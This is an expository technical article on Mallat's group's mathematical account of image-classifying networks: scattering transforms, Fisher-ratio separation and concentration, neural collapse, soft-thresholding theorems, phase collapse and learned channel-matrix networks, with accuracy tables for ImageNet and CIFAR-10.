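# Separation, concentration and phase collapse in Stéphane Mallat's account of image-classifying networks

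## The accuracy gap between fixed wavelet networks and trained ones

A convolutional neural network classifies a photograph by passing it through a stack of filters, whose values it learns from labelled examples. A scattering transform has the same layout, but its filters are wavelets, which are short oscillating patterns defined mathematically in advance and unchanged by training. Stéphane Mallat, who introduced the scattering transform, became known for his work on wavelets and holds the Data Science chair at the Collège de France in Paris. He won the 2025 Gold Medal of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, and now works on the mathematics of neural networks (CNRS, *Between mathematics and computer science*, 2025). In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, including Mallat, aim for a network that is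 "sufficiently simple to be analyzed mathematically" but still matches more complex networks on large problems.

The scattering transform is simple, but it classifies images less accurately than trained networks do. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) put a linear classifier on top of a scattering transform and compared its errors on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with published figures for ResNets, a standard family of trained networks. ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right label is not among its first five guesses.

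| Test | Linear classifier on scattering | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 error | 73.0% | 30.2% (ResNet-18) |
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 54.1% | 10.9% (ResNet-18) |
| CIFAR-10, top-1 error | 27.7% | 8.8% (ResNet-20) |

The same method has an error rate of only 0.8% on the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection. So fixed wavelets work well when the images of a class differ mostly by small movements and distortions, as digits do, but poorly on photographs of dogs, trucks and kitchens.

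### How a scattering transform works

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, and the sums form a new image, or channel. A colour photograph has three channels, and the deeper layers of a network can have several hundred. After the convolution, most networks apply a rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces each number u with max(u, 0), so negative numbers become zero and positive ones stay the same. Training usually also sets a bias b for each channel, which changes the rule to max(u − b, 0), so responses no larger than b become zero.

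In a scattering transform the filter is a complex wavelet. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, used the Morlet wavelet,

ψ(u) = C₁ (e^{iu·ξ} − C₂) e^{−|u|²/(2s²)}.

The factor e^{iu·ξ} produces parallel stripes, and ξ sets their spacing and direction. The last factor is a bell-shaped window of width s, which confines the stripes to a small patch. The constant C₂ makes the wavelet average to zero, so a uniform patch of sky gives no response. Rotating and stretching this pattern yields a family of filters, typically in eight directions and at scales that double each time.

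Because ψ is complex, each coefficient is a complex number z = |z|e^{iφ}. Its modulus |z| measures how strongly the striped pattern is present near that position. Its phase φ tracks where the light and dark bands fall. Suppose the stripes repeat every eight pixels. Moving the image one pixel across them turns the phase by an eighth of a full turn and leaves the modulus nearly as it was. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, put a bound on that "nearly". For a filter of unit norm with centre frequency ξ and bandwidth σ, and an image x that moves by τ pixels to become x_τ, they prove that at every position

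|x_τ ⋆ ψ − e^{−iξ·τ}(x ⋆ ψ)| ≤ σ |τ| ‖x‖,

where ⋆ stands for convolution. A shift therefore acts as a pure change of phase so long as it is small compared with 1/σ, which is roughly the width of the wavelet.

Averaging the wavelet coefficients over a neighbourhood can give a description that ignores small shifts, but a non-linear operation has to be applied to them first. Without it, the positive and negative lobes of the wavelet cancel and the average tends to zero. Bruna and Mallat require this operation to commute with deformations of the image, preserve its energy and never increase the distance between two inputs. Only the modulus meets these conditions, up to a constant phase factor. (A network restricted to real numbers can approximate the modulus by adding the rectified outputs of four filters, each a quarter-cycle from the next, which is why some versions of the transform use rectifiers.)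 The first-order scattering coefficients are then |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ, where φ is a Gaussian blur about 2^J pixels wide. They barely change when the image moves by much less than 2^J pixels.

The blur also wipes out detail, namely how the wavelet's response varies inside the window. A second round of wavelet and modulus recovers much of it:

| |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂ | ⋆ φ.

Bruna and Mallat show two very different images whose first-order coefficients match but whose second-order coefficients differ. Third and later rounds carry so little energy that implementations usually stop after two. With J = 4 scales and L = 8 directions, the transform has 1 + JL + J(J − 1)L²/2 = 417 channels for each colour, or 1,251 in all. The ImageNet figures above use a transform of this size.

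Wavelets handle small deformations better than the ordinary Fourier transform, whose modulus is already unaffected by shifts. If an image stretches by one per cent, every frequency moves by one per cent, which at high frequencies is enough to move a sharp peak entirely away from its old position. A small change in the image then causes a large change in its Fourier description. Wavelet filters get broader in proportion to their frequency, so the peak stays inside the same filter. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, proved more generally that the change in the scattering coefficients is at most proportional to the size of the deformation.

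The transform also keeps the information a classifier would need. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) reconstructed photographs from their scattering coefficients. The reconstructions were good up to J = 4, but had blurring and misplaced features from J = 5. Most of the picture therefore survives at the ImageNet setting, but a linear classifier cannot determine the class from the coefficients.

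The transform does not combine channels. Each channel is processed in its own branch, so no step compares stripes at one angle with stripes at another. Trained networks combine channels at every layer. The simplest way to add this to the transform is a channel matrix, also known as a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the channel values at each image position by the same learned matrix, without using neighbouring positions.

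### What a linear classifier needs

Both kinds of network end in a linear classifier, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the final coefficients and picks the class with the highest score. Because the scores are linear, averaging a score over a class's images gives the same result as computing it from their average coefficients. Two classes with the same average coefficients therefore get the same average scores, whatever the weights.

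Photographs come close to this bad case. An object in CIFAR-10 can sit almost anywhere in the frame, so averaging thousands of trucks or thousands of ships gives a nearly uniform field, and the two averages differ only in overall colour. Zarka and colleagues measured a 60.5% error for a linear classifier on raw CIFAR-10 pixels. On MNIST, where every digit is centred and the average "3" still looks like a 3, the error was 7.4%.

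Distinct averages are not enough if the members of each class scatter so widely that the classes overlap. The Fisher ratio combines the two requirements. Take C classes, and shift the coefficients so that their overall average is zero. Write μ_c for the average of class c and Σ_c for its covariance matrix, which describes how its members spread around μ_c. Let Σ_W be the average of the Σ_c, and Σ_B the average of the matrices μ_c μ_cᵀ, which describes how the class averages spread around zero. The Fisher ratio is

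C⁻¹ Tr(Σ_W⁻¹ Σ_B).

The ratio measures the squared distance of the class averages from the common centre, in units of the spread within classes. In one dimension, two classes with averages at −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of ½ have Σ_B = 1 and Σ_W = ¼, which gives a ratio of 2. Halving the spread or doubling the distance between the averages raises it to 8. Mallat's papers use *concentration* for shrinking the spread and *separation* for moving the averages apart.

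The scattering transform raises the ratio from 19 to 130 on MNIST, but only from 6.7 to 12 on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it reaches just 2.0. These numbers are a rough guide because the ratio depends only on averages and covariances. It describes overlap well when each class is roughly Gaussian, but classes of real images may not be.

### Neural collapse

Trained networks push this ratio very high on the images they train on. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images, and recorded the coefficients that reach the final linear classifier. Four things happened together:

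- The spread within each class shrank towards zero, so that all training images of a class landed on nearly the same point.
- The class averages moved to equal distances from their common centre and to equal angles from one another, as far apart as C points can be under those conditions. The cosine between any two tends to −1/(C − 1), or −1/9 for ten classes.
- The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the class averages.
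- The classifier's decision came to coincide with choosing the nearest class average.

To track the shrinking spread, they plotted Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where † marks a pseudo-inverse. This is in effect an inverted Fisher ratio, and it kept falling well after training error had reached zero.

The pattern is weaker evidence about accuracy than it looks. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, also measured test images and found that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 collapsed its training images but not its test images. They point out that a network could collapse its training set perfectly and classify everything else at random, while networks that see each training image less than once on average can classify well without collapse. Zero training error does not guarantee collapse even on the training images. In the baseline run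 of *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), training accuracy was 100% from epoch 10 (the tenth pass through the data), yet the measure of within-class spread fell only from about 0.3 to about 0.1 under the usual cross-entropy loss. It fell below 0.01 at epoch 310, in a second phase of training.

A milder observation is more relevant to the accuracy gap, because it concerns test images and every layer of the network. In *Building a Regular Decision Boundary with Deep Networks* (2017), Edouard Oyallon, a former collaborator of Mallat's, attached a simple classifier to each layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The classifiers' test accuracy rose in nearly equal steps from one layer to the next. Classes therefore become easier to tell apart throughout the network, not just in its last layers, and an explanation of the gap has to account for what an ordinary layer contributes.

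In 2020 Zarka and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet supplied a mathematical mechanism for any of this. In his lecture slides *A Harmonic Analysis View of Deep Network Theory*, Mallat (2020) showed neural collapse and asked what representation could produce it. He then asked whether prior knowledge about images could provide such a representation without learning, and if not, what a network has to learn.

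### Hybrid networks and the three papers

Oyallon and colleagues had already built hybrids with learned layers on top of a fixed scattering transform. Their results and the 2019 measurements of Zarka and colleagues partly answer that last question by showing how much different learned layers reduce the ImageNet error. A linear classifier on scattering coefficients has a top-1 error of 73.9% (in a slightly different set-up from the one that gave the 73.0% above). A larger classifier with two hidden layers lowers the error to 58.0%. Inserting three learned channel matrices with rectifiers before a classifier of that type lowers it to 43.0%, about the same as the 43.1% of AlexNet, the trained network that led the field in 2012. With a ten-layer ResNet on top of the scattering transform, the error is 31.3%, against 31.1% for the ResNet-18 in the same comparison.

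The drop in error from 58.0% to 43.0% has to come from recombining channels, because the three added layers never compare one image position with another. Oyallon and colleagues found that the weights of the first layer vary smoothly with the angle of the wavelets, so it blurs over neighbouring directions and is insensitive to small rotations. They had no similar explanation for the other two. Zarka and colleagues said they started again partly because there was no mathematical understanding of what the three layers did or why they helped.

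Mallat's group published its own answers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in three successive years. In the 2020 paper, John Zarka, Louis Thiry, Tomás Angles and Mallat replaced the unexplained layers with a single sparse-coding stage, which describes an input as a combination of a few reference vectors from a set called a dictionary. On this account, the gain came from discarding clutter that those vectors do not capture.

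For ICLR 2021, Zarka, Florentin Guth and Mallat moved the learning inside the scattering cascade, with channel matrices at every scale. They argued that rectified wavelets separate the class averages and that soft-thresholding, which subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coefficient and sets the small ones to zero, concentrates each class. A year later, Guth, Zarka and Mallat dropped the thresholds and attributed the accuracy to phase collapse, which removes the phase of wavelet coefficients while keeping their modulus. In *Phase collapse in neural networks* (2022), his summary of that paper, Guth presents sparsity and symmetry as competing theories of deep networks and favors symmetry.

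## What the theorems prove about separating and concentrating classes

In their ICLR 2021 paper, Zarka and colleagues analyse a network one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix F and applies the same non-linear function ρ to each resulting coordinate. A linear classifier then classifies ρ(Fx). Without ρ, the layer would not help the classifier, because a linear classifier applied to Fx is still a linear classifier on x. The paper proves separate results for when ρ is a rectifier and when it is soft-thresholding.

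### Separating averages with a rectifier

In both cases F is a tight frame, meaning that FᵀF = Id. The matrix has p rows and d columns, with p ≥ d, so it maps d coordinates to p coordinates. It preserves the length of every vector, and multiplying Fx by Fᵀ recovers x. The paper also fixes the squared length of every row at d/p. In the plane, the four rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each scaled by 1/√2, form such a frame. A tight frame acts like a rotation into a space with more dimensions, and choosing F amounts to choosing the directions along which ρ acts.

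The rows in this example come in opposite pairs. Each pair produces two values u and −u, and the rectifier keeps only the positive one. No information disappears, because

ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u.

For u = 3 the two outputs are 3 and 0, and for u = −2 they are 0 and 2, so subtracting the second output from the first gives u. The same subtraction, which is linear, recovers Fx from the rectified coordinates, and applying Fᵀ to Fx recovers x.

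Proposition 2.1 of the paper covers any layer Φ that has a linear inverse in this way. The best linear classifier on Φ(x) makes no more errors than the best one on x, and the Fisher ratio of Φ(x) is no lower than that of x. Any score Wx equals WΦ⁻¹ applied to Φ(x), so a linear classifier on Φ(x) can reproduce any linear classifier on x. Zarka and colleagues also show that a linear map never raises the Fisher ratio. Since Φ⁻¹ is linear and maps Φ(x) back to x, the ratio of x cannot exceed that of Φ(x).

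The proposition shows that adding coordinates cannot make the best possible linear classifier for the true distribution of images worse, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. A classifier trained on a limited number of images can still do worse with more coordinates, because having more weights makes it easier to overfit.

Whether there is a gain depends on F. In one example, two equally common classes of points in the plane are both Gaussian with average (0, 0). Class A has variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and class B has the reverse. Their Fisher ratio is 0, and even the best straight line misclassifies about 42% of the points. Rectifying the two coordinates separates the class averages. For a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation s, the average of the rectified value is s/√(2π), or about 0.40s, so the averages become about (0.80, 0.40) for class A and (0.40, 0.80) for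 class B. The opposite rows repeat these values, and the factor 1/√2 shrinks them all equally. The Fisher ratio rises to about 0.18. A linear classifier can now compare |x₁| with |x₂|, because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u), and its error is about 30%. No classifier can do better, because the two classes overlap.

Rotating the axes by 45° removes the gain in the Fisher ratio. Both classes then have variance 2.5 along each diagonal, so every rectified average is about 0.63 in both classes and the ratio stays at 0. So the frame has to suit the data. When Zarka and colleagues trained a frame on small patches of CIFAR-10 images, many of its rows became striped, oriented patterns that resemble wavelets, which is one reason to try wavelets that need no training.

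A wavelet frame can have opposite pairs too. The paper splits each complex filter into four real ones, a quarter-cycle apart, so that every rectified wavelet layer has a linear inverse. With eight directions, each layer multiplies the number of coordinates by 8.25, and four layers would multiply it by more than 4,600, so a practical network has to project the result onto far fewer channels. Proposition 2.1 does not cover this projection, which can lower the Fisher ratio.

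### Concentrating classes with soft-thresholding

Once the class averages differ, shrinking the spread around them also raises the Fisher ratio. Soft-thresholding with threshold λ is the function

ρₜ(u) = sign(u) · max(|u| − λ, 0).

With λ = 1, soft thresholding turns 3 into 2, −3 into −2 and 0.4 into 0. The statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone introduced it in 1994 to remove noise from signals. It works well if a few coordinates carry most of the signal while the noise affects all coordinates equally. Zarka and colleagues treat the variation within a class as noise of this kind. Thresholding destroys information, so Proposition 2.1 no longer applies, and they bound the averages and the spread directly.

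Their Theorem 2.2 models each class as a mixture of Gaussian clouds with centres μ_{c,k} and the same variance σ² in each of the d directions. This is a flexible model, since enough small clouds can cover almost any class. The total variance within classes is then

Tr(Σ_W) = Tr(Σ_M) + σ²d,

where Σ_M describes how the centres spread around their class average and σ²d is the noise. The theorem needs the centres to be sparse. If the coefficients of Fμ_{c,k} stand in order of size, the one at rank r has to be of order r^{−s}, for some s above ½. For simplicity the paper takes F to be an orthogonal basis. After thresholding at λ = σ√(2 log d) and mapping back with Fᵀ, the total variance is at most

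2 Tr(Σ_M) + O(σ^{2−1/s} log d).

The squared distance that each class average moves is also O(σ^{2−1/s} log d).

The exponent comes from counting coefficients. Roughly σ^{−1/s} coefficients of a centre are larger than σ, and each leaves an error of order σ², which adds up to σ^{2−1/s}. Thresholding sets most of the smaller coefficients to zero, and the resulting error is also of order σ^{2−1/s}. The factor log d appears because the threshold is set high enough that noise alone rarely exceeds it in any of the d coordinates.

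Suppose a centre has a million coefficients of sizes 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and σ is 0.01. The noise term σ²d is then 100, while the squared length of the centre is about 1.6. The proof relies on an inequality of Donoho and Johnstone, which limits the remaining noise and the movement of the centre to about 0.57 in total.

The theorem is weaker for the other part of the variance, the spread between centres, because its bound allows that spread to double. The factor of 2 comes from a rough inequality in the proof, so thresholding may not double the spread, but the theorem does not rule it out. If the members of a class differ mainly in their centres, as dogs of many breeds and poses might, the theorem guarantees no reduction in variance. Zarka and colleagues say that their bounds explain the rise in Fisher ratios qualitatively but are not enough to prove a precise bound on the ratios. Their networks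 also use a threshold of 1.5σ, much lower than the 3.5σ or so that the theorem's formula would give for 512 coordinates.

An ordinary rectifier with a bias can do both jobs. The difference ReLU(u − λ) − ReLU(−u − λ) is soft-thresholding. The sum of the same two terms is max(|u| − λ, 0), an absolute value with a dead zone around zero, which can separate averages as in the Gaussian example. The next layer can combine the two terms either way, so one cannot tell from the presence of biased rectifiers in a network which of the two mechanisms makes it accurate.

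### What layers without learned biases cannot represent

The hidden layers in the 2021 paper use a threshold fixed in advance instead of learned biases, which restricts what they can compute. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer and learned biases can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. Theorem 2.3 gives a two-class problem on which the version without learned biases is wrong at least a quarter of the time, however many units it has.

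The counterexample is a pattern of concentric rings. Points lie in random directions from the origin, at distances r spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is positive for r below ¼ or above ¾, and negative in between. With a threshold of zero, the network's output along any ray from the origin is a straight-line function of r, so its sign changes at most once. The label changes twice, so the network gets at least a quarter of each ray wrong. For a positive threshold, the proof places all the points so close to the origin that no hidden unit responds, so the output is the same for all of them.

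This restriction seems to have little effect on accuracy in image classification. The two-layer networks without biases had errors of 1.3% on MNIST and 26.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.6% and 25% for published networks of similar size with biases. Zarka and colleagues conclude that image classification has more structure than the counterexample, and that universal approximation may not explain the performance of neural networks.

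### Why removing the phase separates classes

Guth and colleagues (2022) study a source of variation common to all photographs, the position of objects and patterns. Their Theorem 1 is the bound from the previous section, which shows that a small shift τ changes little except the phase of a wavelet coefficient. The proof uses the fact that a shift multiplies the image's Fourier coefficient at each frequency ω by exactly e^{−iω·τ}. A wavelet lets through only frequencies near its centre ξ, and for those the factor differs from e^{−iξ·τ} by at most |ω − ξ||τ|. Averaging over the band gives the factor σ|τ| in the bound, where σ is the wavelet's bandwidth, not a noise level. Because the bound depends on the norm of the whole image, it gives little information about coefficients that are small relative to that norm.

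Two classes of striped textures show what this means for a linear classifier. Class A has vertical stripes and class B has horizontal ones, with the same spacing and contrast. The stripes start at a random position in every image, so the average image of each class is uniform grey. On class A, a wavelet that matches the vertical stripes has coefficient e^{iθ} at a given pixel, up to a constant factor, where θ depends on where the stripes start. These values are spread evenly around a circle and average to 0. On class B the coefficient is practically 0 in every image, so the two classes still have the same average coefficient.

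Taking the modulus makes the coefficient 1 for every image of class A and leaves it at 0 for class B. The averages now differ, and class A no longer has any spread. Soft-thresholding at 0.4 would turn e^{iθ} into 0.6e^{iθ}, which still averages to 0. Guth and colleagues state more generally in their conference poster that no function that keeps the phase can separate classes whose coefficients are symmetric around zero in this way. The Gaussian example above is the real-valued counterpart, in which the absolute value discards the sign.

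Photographs only partly have this symmetry, since the sky is usually at the top and the subject is often in the middle. Guth and colleagues therefore assume only that positions are random over distances somewhat larger than the wavelet. At larger scales, the phase can contain useful information about where things are, so discarding it could reduce accuracy.

### Building the modulus from rectifiers

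Most networks use real filters and rectifiers and contain no explicit modulus, but they can still compute one. Write z = |z|e^{iφ} for a complex wavelet coefficient. A real filter made from the same wavelet, with its stripes shifted by a phase α, gives the response |z| cos(φ − α), and the rectifier keeps the positive part. As α runs through a full turn, the positive part of the cosine covers an area of 2, whatever φ is. Therefore

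|z| = ½ ∫ ReLU(|z| cos(φ − α)) dα,

with the integral over a full turn, and the phase has dropped out.

A network has a finite number of filters, so it can only sum over a finite number of phases. With four phases a quarter-turn apart, the sum of the rectified responses is |Re z| + |Im z|, which equals |z|(|cos φ| + |sin φ|). This is |z| when φ is 0 and 1.41|z| when φ is 45°, so moving the stripes by an eighth of their spacing can change the result by a factor of √2. Guth and colleagues call four phases a good approximation, which seems fair for separating averages. In the stripes example, the averages become about 1.27 and 0, and the remaining spread in class A is about a tenth of its average. Eight phases would reduce the variation with φ from 41% to 8%.

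### Why repetition helps one mechanism more than the other

With phase collapse, a second layer can reveal differences between classes that the first layer does not. When positions are random, a linear classifier can use only the average of each channel over the image. If those averages are the same for two classes, applying wavelet filters and a modulus again produces new averages that may differ.

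Combining channels between the two steps can also separate classes that look the same in each channel alone. Suppose that in class A, patches with both vertical and horizontal stripes alternate with blank patches, while in class B, patches of vertical stripes alternate with patches of horizontal ones. In both classes, each channel is active in half the patches. A plain scattering transform never combines channels, so it detects the same on-off pattern in both classes. If a channel matrix first adds the two channels, the sum alternates between 2 and 0 in class A but is 1 everywhere in class B. A second wavelet that matches the spacing of the patches then responds only to class A.

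According to Guth and colleagues, training chooses channel matrices for which the averages after the next modulus differ as much as possible between classes. These averages measure sparsity, so the useful channel combinations are sparse for some classes and not for others. This explains how depth can help, but the paper does not prove that every extra layer improves accuracy.

The paper argues that thresholding stops helping after one step. Suppose the class averages differ slightly and Gaussian noise hides the difference. If an orthogonal change of basis D makes the averages sparse, thresholding Dx for an input x removes much of the noise. A second threshold would remove more only if another change of basis D′ made the result sparser. Theorems 2 and 3 suggest that no such D′ exists.

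Both theorems measure sparsity by the ℓ¹ norm, the sum of the sizes of the coefficients. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) have the same length, but their ℓ¹ norms are 1 and 2, and the sparser one has the smaller norm. Theorem 2 concerns a random complex vector X with d coordinates and a unitary matrix D, the complex version of a rotation. If φ(DX) stands for the phases of the coefficients and H for entropy, a measure of randomness, then

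H(φ(DX) given |DX|) ≥ H(X) − d − 2d log(E‖DX‖₁ / d).

A rotation does not change the total entropy. When the coefficients are sparse, their sizes can account for less of that entropy, so the phases must account for more.

Theorem 3 assumes the extreme case, in which the phases are uniform and independent of the sizes. Theorem 2 cannot establish this by itself. A coefficient with a given average size has limited entropy, which caps the theorem's right-hand side at 1 + log(π/2), or about 1.45, per coefficient, while completely random phases have an entropy of log 2π, or about 1.84. Guth and colleagues support the assumption with earlier measurements that found such phases in the wavelet coefficients of natural images.

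Under this assumption, Theorem 3 states that no unitary D′ can reduce the expected ℓ¹ norm of the thresholded coefficients below C_d times its present value. Each new coefficient is a weighted sum of old ones with random phases, like a walk in the plane whose steps point in random directions. The steps partly cancel, but the average distance from the start is at least C_d times the square root of the sum of the squared step lengths. The paper's proof shows only that C_d is positive in each dimension d. It does not rule out that C_d shrinks towards zero as d grows, which would make the bound very weak for a layer with hundreds of channels. Numerical tests suggested that C_d is about 0.886 in every dimension.

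An older result proves that value. The bound on the walk is a case of Khintchine's inequality for random points on the unit circle, which are called Steinhaus variables. Sawa (1985) dealt with this case in *The best constant in the Khintchine inequality for complex Steinhaus variables*. Rapaport, Tkocz and Wu (2025), in *Negative Moments of Steinhaus Sums*, credit Sawa with finding the best constant for sums of any length. It equals √π/2, or about 0.886. Theorem 3 therefore holds with this constant in every dimension, and a change of basis can lower the ℓ¹ norm by at most about 11%.

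The step from there to classification is still informal, and Guth and colleagues call their explanation qualitative. The theorems limit sparsity but give no bound on classification error, and they cover only unitary changes of basis, not frames with more rows than columns. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Guth calls models based on thresholding and sparsity "neither sufficient nor necessary" to explain the accuracy of deep networks. The theorems support the claim that these models are not sufficient, for thresholds that follow one another directly, while the claim that they are not necessary depends on experiments.

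A second threshold can help further if a phase collapse comes between the two, because the collapse removes the random phases that would otherwise prevent any further gain. The network in the 2021 paper has this arrangement, with a layer of rectified wavelets before each thresholding step, so the 2022 theorems do not contradict its results.

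## Networks that learn only channel matrices, and how accurate they are

Mallat's group built three kinds of network to find out how little learning a scattering transform needs to classify photographs as well as a trained network. In all three, the wavelets stay fixed and training adjusts matrices that combine channels. The networks differ in where they place these matrices and which non-linear function they use with them.

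### One dictionary after the last scale (2020)

The first network starts with a fixed scattering transform, which turns a photograph into a 14 by 14 grid with 1,539 channels at each position. A learned linear map L reduces these to 256. Let β be the 256 numbers at one position. The network describes β as a combination of vectors from a learned dictionary D, a matrix with 2,048 columns of length 1. The code α has one coefficient for each column, none of them negative, and should make

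½‖β − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding β. The second is λ times the sum of the coefficients, so a larger λ gives a sparser code.

No simple formula gives the best code, so the network approximates it in 12 layers. It starts from α₀ = 0, and layer n computes

αₙ = ReLU(αₙ₋₁ + Dᵀ(β − Dαₙ₋₁) − λₙ).

The difference β − Dαₙ₋₁ is the part of the signal that the current code misses. Multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how well each dictionary vector matches that part, and the coefficients go up or down accordingly. Subtracting λₙ and rectifying then sets the weak coefficients to zero.

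The threshold λₙ shrinks by the same factor at every layer until it reaches λ. The first layers therefore keep only the strongest matches, and later layers add weaker ones. Methods that approach a hard problem through a series of easier ones are called homotopy methods. The older algorithm ISTA keeps its threshold fixed and takes smaller steps. Zarka and colleagues compared the codes after 12 steps with the best possible code and found a relative squared error of 0.45 for ISTA, 0.23 for its accelerated version FISTA and 0.02 for the homotopy algorithm.

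Adding the sparse code to scattering raises accuracy substantially. On ImageNet, with the same classifier of two hidden layers, top-5 accuracy rises from 65.3% to 81.0%, compared with 79.1% for AlexNet, and top-1 accuracy rises from 42.0% to 59.2%. With a linear classifier, top-1 accuracy rises more, from 26.1% to 51.6%.

Only about 4% of the code's 2,048 coefficients are non-zero, or roughly 80. The rebuilt signal Dα differs from β by about half the length of β. Zarka and colleagues interpret the missing part as clutter, meaning variation within classes that carries little information about the label. They tested this by giving the classifier Dα instead of the code. Dα has 256 channels, the same number as β, and top-5 accuracy was still 79.3%. Most of the gain therefore comes from discarding this part of β, and little comes from the code's larger number of coordinates.

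The map L combines each position with its neighbours as well as mixing channels, so it is not a pure channel matrix. It holds 3.5 million of the 4 million parameters learned before the classifier. Replacing it with principal component analysis, a standard statistical compression, lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points and leaves only the dictionary's half million parameters. AlexNet has 61.1 million parameters according to *MAPS* (2026), a test of vision models on synthetic 3D scenes, but only 2.5 million of them come before its classifier.

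The link between this network's accuracy and its mathematical explanation is weak. In one variant, a second learned matrix Wᵀ replaces Dᵀ in the iteration. Top-5 accuracy rises to 83.7%, but the layers no longer compute a sparse code in the sense defined above, and Zarka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical understanding of this variant. Even with Dᵀ, a network of 8 layers is nearly as accurate as one of 12, although its codes are less exact, so good classification doesn't seem to depend on solving the sparse-coding problem precisely.

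The convergence theorem doesn't cover the trained network either. It guarantees that the error shrinks exponentially with depth if sμ < ½, where s is the number of non-zero coefficients and μ is the largest absolute value of the dot product between two dictionary vectors, but in the trained network sμ is about 60.

No dictionary of this size could meet the condition with such codes, because 2,048 vectors in 256 dimensions cannot all be nearly perpendicular. The Welch bound, a standard result, implies that μ is at least 0.058, so the theorem can apply only to codes with eight or fewer non-zero coefficients. Zarka and colleagues attribute the strict condition to a crude estimate in their proof, and the algorithm still converged exponentially in their experiments. With the second matrix, the corresponding product rises to about 300 and convergence fails.

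### Learning at every scale (2021)

The 2021 network of Zarka and colleagues has learned matrices at every scale, in stages of two layers each:

- The first layer applies fixed wavelet filters and a rectifier, and then a learned channel matrix P that reduces the number of channels.
- The second layer applies a learned tight frame F along the channels, then a threshold, and then Fᵀ to return to the original number of channels.

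The ImageNet network has six stages, or 12 layers, and the CIFAR-10 network has four. In the last ImageNet stages, F expands 512 channels to 2,048 and Fᵀ brings them back to 512. The only learned biases are in the final linear classifier. To keep F a tight frame, a correction follows each training step:

F ← (1 + a)F − aFFᵀF,

where a is a small constant. This pulls FᵀF back towards the identity.

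Zarka and colleagues measured the effect of each addition. The third row of this table is for soft-thresholding, and the fourth is for a ReLU with a fixed, lower threshold (thresholded ReLU).

| Network | ImageNet top-1 error | ImageNet Fisher ratio | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 Fisher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering | 73.0% | 2.0 | 27.7% | 12 |
| Learned P only | 42.3% | 18 | 12.8% | 20 |
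| Learned P and F, soft-thresholding | 31.4% | 51 | 8.0% | 43 |
| Learned P and F, thresholded ReLU | 29.7% | 44 | 7.6% | 41 |

The largest drop in error comes from learning P, before any thresholding. P is linear and cannot raise the Fisher ratio by itself, so the improvement must come from how the next wavelets and rectifier transform the channels it combines. On ImageNet, some of the drop may come from the number of scales, since the fixed transform has four and the learned networks have six.

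Thresholding lowers the ImageNet error by another 11 to 13 points. The soft-thresholding and thresholded ReLU versions both beat ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 (8.8% error), but only the thresholded ReLU beats ResNet-18 on ImageNet (30.2% error). This fits poorly with an explanation based on concentration, because soft-thresholding is the purer form of concentration, while a thresholded ReLU can also separate class averages. The more accurate version also has the lower Fisher ratio, 44 against 51, so ranking these two networks by that ratio gives the wrong order. On ImageNet, the ratio also doesn't measure how the channels are arranged across the image, because Zarka and colleagues treated each position as a separate sample to keep the calculation manageable.

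They also followed the ratio through the layers of the CIFAR-10 network with the thresholded ReLU:

| Layer | Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher ratio | 1.8 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 22 | 25 | 40 |

The odd layers contain the wavelets and the even layers contain the thresholds. The first wavelet layer raises the ratio by about 9. After that, the four threshold layers together add 28, and the three remaining wavelet layers together add only 1. Layer 3 lowers the ratio, which can happen because P discards channels.

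These layers use the thresholded ReLU, so the figures don't show how much of the rise comes from concentration, though it appears to account for most of the rise after the first layer. The ratios also depend on how they are measured. The input has a ratio of 1.8 here, but the figure for raw CIFAR-10 pixels in the first section was 6.7. Zarka and colleagues used training images for the layer-by-layer figures because estimates from the smaller test set are unstable when there are many coordinates.

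Top-5 error on ImageNet falls from 19.0% for the 2020 network to 10.7%, even though the classifier is now linear. Zarka and colleagues conclude that the network has to learn at each scale, not just on the output of the last one.

### Keeping only the modulus (2022)

In the learned scattering network of Guth and colleagues, which has no thresholds, each layer computes

xⱼ₊₁ = |W Pⱼ xⱼ|.

Here Pⱼ is a learned channel matrix with complex entries, and W is a fixed set of filters made up of one blur and complex wavelets in eight directions (four on CIFAR-10). The network has 11 of these layers on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10, followed by a linear classifier. The scale grows by a factor of √2 per layer instead of 2, which allows twice as many layers.

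The paper calls the modulus the network's only non-linearity, although each layer also divides the channels at each position by their overall length, which is strictly speaking non-linear too. This division rescales all the channels at a position by the same factor, so it cannot act as a threshold that removes some and keeps others.

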